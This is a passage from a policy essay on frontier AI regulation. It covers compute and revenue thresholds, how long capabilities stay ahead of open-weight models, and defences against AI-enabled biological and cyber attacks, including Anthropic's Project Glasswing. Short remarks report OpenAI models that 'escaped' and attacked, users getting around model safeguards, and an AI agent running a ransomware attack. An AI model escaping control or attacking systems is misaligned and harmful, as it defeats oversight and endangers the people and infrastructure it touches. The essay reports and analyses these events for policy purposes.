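The revenue test in California and New York is a rough version of the same idea. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but had no product on sale could train a frontier model while earning far less than $500 million. California would treat it as a frontier developer but exempt it from publishing a full safety framework. A test based on research spending would cover it. The state laws otherwise resemble a mixture that Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider, in which a compute threshold determines which developers are covered and the duties concern how the company manages risk in general.

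### The frontier or a fixed danger?

Entity-based rules and frontier-relative thresholds both mark the frontier by picking out whoever is spending or training the most at the time. Hooker's ranking does too, although she proposed it as an alternative to compute thresholds. A small company that spends $5 million to reproduce a dangerous capability from three years earlier would escape all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave this gap deliberately, since their proposal concerns the new kinds of risk that the most advanced systems may create.

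Capability thresholds mark a fixed level of danger, so they naturally suit what Toner calls a fixed-capability target. The executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models in an attempt to do the same with compute. The attempt shows how difficult this is, because the threshold was not based on a known relationship between compute and biological danger, and Heim and Koessler doubted that one had been established.

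The two general thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, originally marked the frontier. The American threshold was just above the compute used for the largest models of 2023, and the European one covered the few leading models of the time. Since at least April 2025, the largest models have used more than ten times the compute at which the EU's duties begin. The European threshold now covers the frontier and a growing number of models behind it, but it still doesn't mark the point at which models become dangerous, because the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability keeps falling. The 10^26 threshold is undergoing the same change a few years later, although the revenue test limits the heaviest duties in California and New York to large companies.

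Raising these numbers as training runs grow would make them better markers of the frontier, but it would not help a government whose target is a fixed level of capability.

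## How long does a capability stay at the frontier?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it about three and a half months later, judging by Epoch AI's table of scores. The first open-weight model to outscore GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out. Open-weight models of that class are still far too large for an ordinary home computer.

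How long GPT-5's abilities stayed at the frontier depends on who else must have them before they stop counting as frontier abilities. The *competitor lag* ends when another well-funded developer matches a capability. The *open-weight lag* ends when anyone can download a model that has it. The *home lag* ends when an individual can run such a model on their own hardware, and being able to train one at home takes longer still. A government that wants to know how many companies it must oversee needs the competitor lag, while a hospital preparing for attackers whose models have no safeguards needs the open-weight lag. People often quote the open-weight lag as if it measured the others too.

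### Between leading companies

The scores above come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Gemini 3 Pro held the top score for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 eight weeks later with Claude Opus 4.6, and Google passed Anthropic two weeks after that. Meta was further behind. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about as well as Opus 4.6 had in February.

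Most of these differences are a point or two, less than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order is unreliable. Still, the competitor lag among the leaders has recently been a few weeks to a few months, so one company can do little to delay a capability by withholding its own model. If Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6, customers could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out the same day and scored slightly higher.

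These are lags between public releases. A company may have a model for months before selling it, so outsiders can't tell exactly when each company first had a given capability.

### From closed models to open weights

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

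The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better." Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months.

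A rough calculation supports the six-month estimate. The average gap in 2026 was eight points, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an eight-point gain takes almost seven months. Together, the estimates suggest that an open-weight model might have caught up after four months and probably has after six.

Even six months may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model without enough public results.

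Open-weight developers also took longer than the average to match some advances. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, an independent benchmark. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, appeared about four months later but did not close the gap.

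General scores are a poor guide to any particular danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI used two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

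In the second kind of test, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot keep to a long plan.

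AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The shorter estimate may still be slightly too long, because AISI did not tune its setup to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

Epoch AI's index page *Open-weight models* reports two newer measurements, one for hacking and one for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It gives the results but not the methods.

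| Source | What it measured | Period or publication date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
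| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag on the general index grew slightly, while AISI's lag for hacking shrank. The October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the hacking lag has grown again. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general lag at four to eight months in December 2025. A lag of about half a year fits most of the recent evidence.

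All the measurements are retrospective, however. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that the time open-weight models took to match a given score does not show how far they trail the best model. On another general index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to reach 60.

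In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

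A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

The open-weight lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their weights. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations, which would cost around $50 million at the 2024 chip prices in Sastry and colleagues' paper. The developers who currently set the lag are therefore well funded. If they stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow even if training became no harder.

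### From a data centre to a desk

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared leading models with the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500. The small models matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on a difficult science test in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

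The lag for models that run on a gaming chip looks longer when people judge the answers. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two responses, Google's Gemma 2 27B matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 after a year. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer than test scores suggest. The comparison is also more than a year old, and newer estimates of the lag for open-weight models can't replace it, because most leading open-weight models need far more memory than a gaming chip has.

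Someone who only wants to use a large open-weight model can pay a provider to run it instead of owning the hardware. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models. But a provider can cut off a customer, so a government relying on cloud providers to detect misuse should focus most on the home lag.

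Training a comparable model at home would take much longer. How much longer depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Three, six or sixty times a year?

The threefold figure describes a broad trend in which algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for up to sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of 16- to 60-fold is for *catch-up* progress rather than progress at the frontier. It measures how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given level of ability shrinks once someone has reached that level.

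One dataset can reproduce much of the disagreement. In their "secret sauce" study, Mertens and colleagues report three different reductions in the compute needed to reach a given score on MMLU-Pro. The yearly rates below are simple conversions of their results.

| Comparison | Total fall in compute | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Methods shared across the field, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
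| Smallest model from a major developer that reaches a low fixed score | 50-fold | 6-fold |
| Smallest model from any developer that reaches the same score | Nearly 8,000-fold | 60-fold |

The last two rates assume that the fall took the full 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data. If the smallest model appeared earlier, the fall was faster. Mertens and colleagues mention the 8,000-fold figure only in passing and don't publish the detailed results behind it.

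The first row compares typical models, and the other two compare record-holders. A record can improve because more people attempt it, even if the typical attempt does not get better. This effect could be large because efficiency varies widely between models. Even among models from the same company, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, after adjusting for release dates.

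Two models in Epoch AI's table show how misleading such comparisons can be. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025, after an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations of training. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 4 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. Most of the difference probably reflects how the two companies work rather than what the field learned in those three months. Attributing all of it to progress in algorithms would imply that they improve nearly 4,000-fold a year.

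Developers also use large models to build small ones. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" among a company's private advantages, but the compute used for the teacher isn't included in the student's total. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of their 50-fold series, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model. These shortcuts don't work at the frontier, which is one reason catch-up can be so much faster.

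Models trained to reason may need less training compute to reach a given score but more compute each time someone uses them. Counting only training compute can therefore exaggerate how far the total compute needed has fallen.

A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger should use a catch-up rate, even though it is harder to measure. In the previous section's example, a capability fell below the EU's threshold after 2.1 years of threefold progress a year. This would take ten months if progress were 16-fold a year, and less than seven months if it were 60-fold.

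The same range applies to training at home. One H100 chip would have needed about 2,100 years to train GPT-4 in 2023, so algorithms must become about 2,100 times as efficient for one chip to do it in a year. That takes seven years if efficiency grows threefold each year, 4.3 years if it grows sixfold and 1.9 years if it grows 60-fold. At the fastest rate, someone with one chip could have started such a run in early 2025. This seems doubtful for a person working from scratch, because the fastest rates include help from larger models.

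### Do small developers benefit from the same discoveries?

Some methods are only useful in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these *compute-dependent*, and calls methods that help at any scale *compute-independent*. The paper measures a method by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute needed without the method divided by the compute needed with it to reach the same performance.

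Researchers tested several methods on small language models. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5. Compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and only matched the older methods as the models grew. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the researchers, suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains so far. That figure comes mainly from earlier publications, because the experiments never reached a scale at which these methods clearly helped.

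If it is right, large developers have an advantage in finding the most important methods, because they can afford to test methods at the necessary scale. But using a method may require only a modest scale. The transformer, the most important compute-dependent method, already gave a gain of more than 20 in a 2017 training run of 3.3 × 10^18 operations. At Sastry and colleagues' prices, that run would cost less than $20. "Mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each input, gives its largest gains above about 10^23 operations, or roughly $500,000. A developer with $5 million could use both methods fully, while one with $100,000 might have to do without mixture of experts.

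Josephson concludes that restricting hardware should slow the discovery of the biggest improvements, but that compute-independent methods will keep accumulating, which makes it harder to choose a compute threshold that catches every significant model.

### Will cheap models catch up with the best?

The "secret sauce" study attributes most of the best models' performance to compute, while the "meek models" paper predicts that a developer on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the leader. The two seem to give opposite answers, although Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both.

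Part of the conflict disappears when their measures are compared. Mertens and colleagues fit this equation, where s is a model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + effects of date, developer and model

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to it, however large the model is. Suppose a large developer has 20 times the compute of a small one but is otherwise identical.

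| Small developer's score | Large developer's score | Gap in points | Small developer's mistakes relative to the large one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 24 | 1.9 times as many |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 2.6 times as many |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 2.8 times as many |

As both developers improve, the gap in their scores almost disappears, as the "meek models" paper would predict. But the small developer's model now makes more mistakes relative to the other developer's model than it did before, so it has not caught up for someone who needs long runs without mistakes.

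The two studies still disagree about the returns to compute. The "meek models" paper assumes diminishing returns and gives all developers the same methods and data. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on that work, reports that extra compute for running a model also has diminishing returns. It cites price and performance data on commercial models, which it calls suggestive and sparse. In these data, models with fixed running budgets converge quickly on the leaders.

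Mertens and colleagues' own results offer weak evidence of diminishing returns. When they split the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds among the smaller models but only 0.47 among the larger ones. Each half contains just 61 models, so this is far from conclusive.

Mertens and colleagues' estimate of compute's role at the frontier is also less secure than it appears. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the year to September 2023, with GPT-4.5, and find that training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two. But GPT-4 was available before Llama 2 and scored higher on Epoch AI's index, 126 to 113. Starting from GPT-4 would reduce the growth to about 190-fold. The GPT-4.5 figure is an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's later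 Grok 4. Scaling remained the largest influence when Mertens and colleagues removed all estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure, but this also removed several of the largest models.

Frontier oversight and proliferation should stay separate as long as the leaders can keep buying much more compute than everyone else, if Mertens and colleagues are right. If the "meek models" paper is right instead, preparing for proliferation becomes more urgent and oversight of the largest developers slowly loses its value. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests that regulation can target large companies while they still have a substantial lead, and that those companies could develop safety procedures before powerful models become common. After that, it suggests, governments may have to consider regulating data, algorithms and research results, which early advocates of compute governance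 thought much harder to control than compute.

The open-weight lag cannot settle whether the "meek models" prediction is right, because open-weight developers spend tens of millions of dollars and have been increasing their budgets. A better test would train models from scratch every year on the same small budget, without help from a larger model, and compare them with the leading models on tasks that have no maximum score. If the low-budget models fell further behind each year, the prediction would look wrong, or at least very far from coming true. Researchers would also need reliable figures for the compute used to train the largest models and the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. Leading developers rarely publish either, but regulators could ask for both in the notifications that the EU already requires.

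## What is proposed for capabilities that many actors can reach?

If recent lags continue, a dangerous capability that first appears in a leading model will probably appear in an open-weight model about half a year later. After that, no developer can withdraw it. Governments can try to keep such models away from people who would misuse them, or try to reduce the damage from misuse. Most practical plans include some of both but differ on which should be the main aim.

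### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for restricting access to technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would let technologies that mainly help defenders spread freely. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. In their view, AI favours attackers in biology and in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

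A pathogen multiplies while researchers look for a treatment. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, although its members had limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group make something far deadlier.

Infrastructure suffers from what Hendrycks and colleagues call "patch lag", in which some operators go years or even decades without installing the software updates, or patches, that repair flaws. They may be unable to switch the system off, the developer may have gone out of business, or the new version may not work with old equipment. An attacker needs only one remaining flaw, so the defender has to repair them all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

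Their plan has three parts:

- *Compute security* would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them, and a chip could disable itself after crossing a forbidden border.
- *Information security* would protect model weights and research ideas from terrorists and disloyal employees. It would not try to keep out the most capable foreign spies, because this could take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.
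- *AI security* would make models refuse dangerous requests and filter what they produce. Virologists and others with a good reason could get fuller access after an identity check. If someone used a model to cause serious harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that restricting compute would substantially limit what terrorists can do, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. This shows that larger training runs produce better models, but a given capability won't necessarily always need the same amount of compute. Terrorists may also be able to download a suitable model instead of training one.

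Much therefore depends on another of their proposals, an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Such a ban would have to include China. In early July 2026, six of the seven best open-weight models were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute. The ban would also have to cover smaller developers as training costs fell.

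Toner makes essentially this objection to controls that target a fixed level of capability, because such controls become more invasive and less effective as the capability gets cheaper. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent access indefinitely. But she also criticises supporters of open-weight models who think that showing restrictions won't work settles the argument, since the danger would remain.

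### Making use of the delay

Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to build defences. Society can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and by forecasting dangerous capabilities more clearly so that preparation can begin sooner. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

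*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, gives some reason to think forecasting can work. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a programming test would reach 87% a year later. Several leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability caused alarm that April.

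However, the test measures programming, and AISI considered Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Governments may be able to use a steady trend in general skill to see that a danger is approaching, but not to predict the month it will arrive.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Overhauling the security of power companies and hospitals might take much longer. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

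### The path from a capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what to prepare. Two of its five authors, Heim and Anderljung, also helped write several of the earlier papers on compute and frontier regulation. The paper distinguishes *capability-modifying interventions*, which change what developers build or who can use it, from *societal adaptation*, which reduces the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Climate policy contains a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

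Their framework divides the path to harm into five stages, which they illustrate with a criminal who writes deceptive emails:

1. *Development*: a company builds a model that can write convincing messages.
2. *Diffusion*: the criminal gets access to the model.
3. *Use*: the criminal sends the messages to employees of an arms manufacturer.
4. *Initial harm*: an employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
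5. *Impact*: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

Capability-modifying interventions act before the first two stages. A company might decide not to build the model, or might offer it only through a service it monitors. Adaptation acts before the last three stages.

*Avoidance* makes the harmful use more difficult or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its employees' contact details harder to find, and the state could make punishment more likely. Punishment comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because its main purpose is to deter people. *Defence* reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. The manufacturer could train employees to recognise deceptive emails and let very few of them open sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the consequences of a successful attempt. The manufacturer could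 store some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't tell which to trust.

The framework helps people think of possible measures but does not rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of their examples. They also recommend that leading companies release new models in stages to give society more time. Staged release is a capability-modifying intervention, so they rely partly on controlling access even in a paper devoted to adaptation.

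Their own examples cover elections, infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI systems. The table also applies the framework to a biological attack, using measures that Toner suggests.

| Type of measure | Biological attack | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Screen orders for DNA and other materials | Detect intruders early and cooperate across borders to prosecute them |
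| Defence | Stockpile protective equipment; develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens | Find and patch flaws; share warnings |
| Remedy | Detect outbreaks quickly; produce treatments at short notice | Install backup power, rehearse repairs, compensate victims |

### Preparing for a biological attack

If an open-weight model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the novice would still need DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening would work however cheaply the model was trained. Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, included rules on such screening. But an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen, and the list may not cover a new pathogen.

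If someone releases a pathogen, protective equipment can prevent infections before anyone has identified the pathogen. Toner also suggests investing in a universal flu vaccine and in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, since nobody can know which virus an attacker will choose.

Disease monitoring lets health authorities respond to an outbreak earlier. If infections double every five days, authorities who notice it 20 days sooner will face a sixteenth as many infections when they begin to act. They then need factories that can quickly produce a vaccine or treatment.

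Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that governments can't wait for a dangerous biological model and then improvise. They recommend setting up DNA screening, disease monitoring and stockpiles ahead of time, though they describe perfect resilience to pathogens as nearly impossible. Most of these measures take far longer than half a year to build.

The case for restricting access to models, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, may therefore be strongest in biology. But controlling chips is a poor way to do this, because specialised biological models such as AlphaFold can need far less compute than large language models. DNA screening seems more promising because it controls access to synthetic DNA, which an attacker needs whichever model they use.

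### Preparing for a cyberattack

In software, defenders can sometimes remove the danger by fixing the flaw that causes it. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, report it to the program's maintainers, write and test a patch, and get users to install it. Security researchers conventionally give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3 could already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's first recommendation to organisations in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* is to close the gap between a patch's release and its installation, because AI models are very good at recognising known flaws in systems that still have them.

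Aspen Digital cites two figures that suggest many organisations will still have a security flaw when attackers start using it. On average, less than a day now passes between the publication of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. For flaws on a US government list of those known to have been exploited, the median time organisations take to complete repairs has risen from 32 days to 43. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because one is a mean and the other a median, and they describe different sets of flaws.

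Those organisations need ways to keep operating and recover. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. How quickly a service recovers depends on what the attacker damages. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that a grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, while a water plant could take days to restore. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a worse case in which attackers use hacked thermostats to create power surges that burn out transformers. Replacing these can take years, so a utility without spares could do little after the attack.

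### Defending with a stronger model

Bernardi and colleagues also recommend giving defenders the best models so they can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Heim expressed a similar hope in 2023. How much this helps depends on three conditions.

**Defenders' lead must last long enough to fix flaws.** If attackers will have an equivalent model in six months, defenders need to find a flaw, confirm it, patch it and install the patch before then. A better model might cut the time to find the flaw from months to hours, but a hospital that takes nine months to install updates would still be exposed.

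**The field must not favour attackers too heavily.** Software has an advantage over biology here because a single patch can protect every user who installs it. This works well for browsers that update themselves but poorly for old control systems in a water plant, where the slow patching that worries Hendrycks and colleagues limits what even an excellent defensive model could achieve.

**Defenders need permission to act.** Pilz and colleagues had worried about defensive systems that would need access to private messages or sensitive networks. In 2026, some defenders could not get permission to use the models themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's escaped models, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests for forensic help. According to Aspen Digital, Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its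 own machines.

Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after a report that users could get around their safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the result as a worldwide ban on access, which lasted until the end of the month. Aspen Digital notes that organisations must now plan for losing a model they rely on.

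### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had begun a large practical test of these ideas two months earlier. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

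The model had already found some very old flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers fixed both before Anthropic announced them.

Anthropic published a progress report six weeks later, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

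OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave vetted defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast this broader access with Glasswing's small group and report that OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration". A larger group can protect more systems, but it also gives attackers more chances to get access by posing as defenders or stealing an account.

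Anthropic also widened access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic launched a larger programme that security teams could apply to join, with three levels of access.

### More flaws found than repaired

The clearest figures concern open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

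Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. The last two rows below are derived from the others.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
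| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the software world was already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90-day window had passed for the older reports, so it could no longer explain their missing patches. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

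The comparison has limits. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and maintainers may reasonably decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. A patch also protects only those who install it, and the count does not measure how many do.

Maintainers are one bottleneck, and reporting flaws to them is another. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reported only about 13% of them. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but just 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a check. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others.

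These delays create risks of their own. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had presumably found these flaws too, and an attacker could have done the same.

Repairs went much faster where companies worked on their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for businesses, customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws, although Anthropic did not say how serious they were. It attributes much of the difference to companies being able to repair their code directly, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. More money and staff for maintainers might therefore improve security more than a model that finds even more flaws. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, but someone still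 has to test each one, because a faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024.

The US government has started to address the backlog. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, told federal agencies to prioritise flaws that are exposed to the internet, already used by attackers, easy to exploit automatically, or likely to do serious damage. In July, the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate reports and repairs. Aspen Digital welcomes both but says the public details of Gold Eagle do not cover how it will check patches or help organisations that can't afford to install them.

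### How long did the head start last?

OpenAI quickly caught up with Anthropic on at least one measure. On 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement, AISI reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of AISI's complex simulated attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2 appeared in June, and the security company XBOW said the model would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier. Kimi K3 followed in mid-July but was still well below the leading models at hacking. Glasswing's members therefore had at least three months before anyone could download a model that matched Mythos's overall hacking ability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within six to twelve months.

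The head start in finding flaws may have been shorter. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries with older, publicly available Claude models, which he connected to software that gave them tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. A start-up called Aisle claims to have matched or exceeded Mythos on some open-source programs, partly with open-weight models. A flaw is easier to find when one knows that it exists, so these results do not prove that the older models would have found as many by themselves. But they resemble Toner's worry that a new technique could make models already in circulation more dangerous.

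The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results do not refute this, because its simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview could be unusually good at whole attacks without being unusually good at the first step, finding flaws. In that case, keeping the model private would have delayed complete automated attacks more than it delayed the discovery of flaws.

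Attackers without access to Mythos were also using AI. In May, Google stopped an attack that used a previously unknown flaw and a method that it believes the attackers developed with AI. In July, the security company Sysdig described what may be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end. When part of the attack failed, the agent rewrote its code in 31 seconds. The number of patches does not show how many such attacks Glasswing prevented.

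### Who chooses the defenders?

Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and most of the first group were large American companies. For the June expansion, it looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that a major attack could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people with few participants, but it excludes almost every individual hospital or town water company.

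Small organisations may be in the most danger. Meserole points out that many could once get by with weak security because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time, but automation means attacking them takes less effort. Glasswing helps them indirectly when a partner fixes software they use and they install the update. Many don't have the staff to install updates promptly or the money to hire them.

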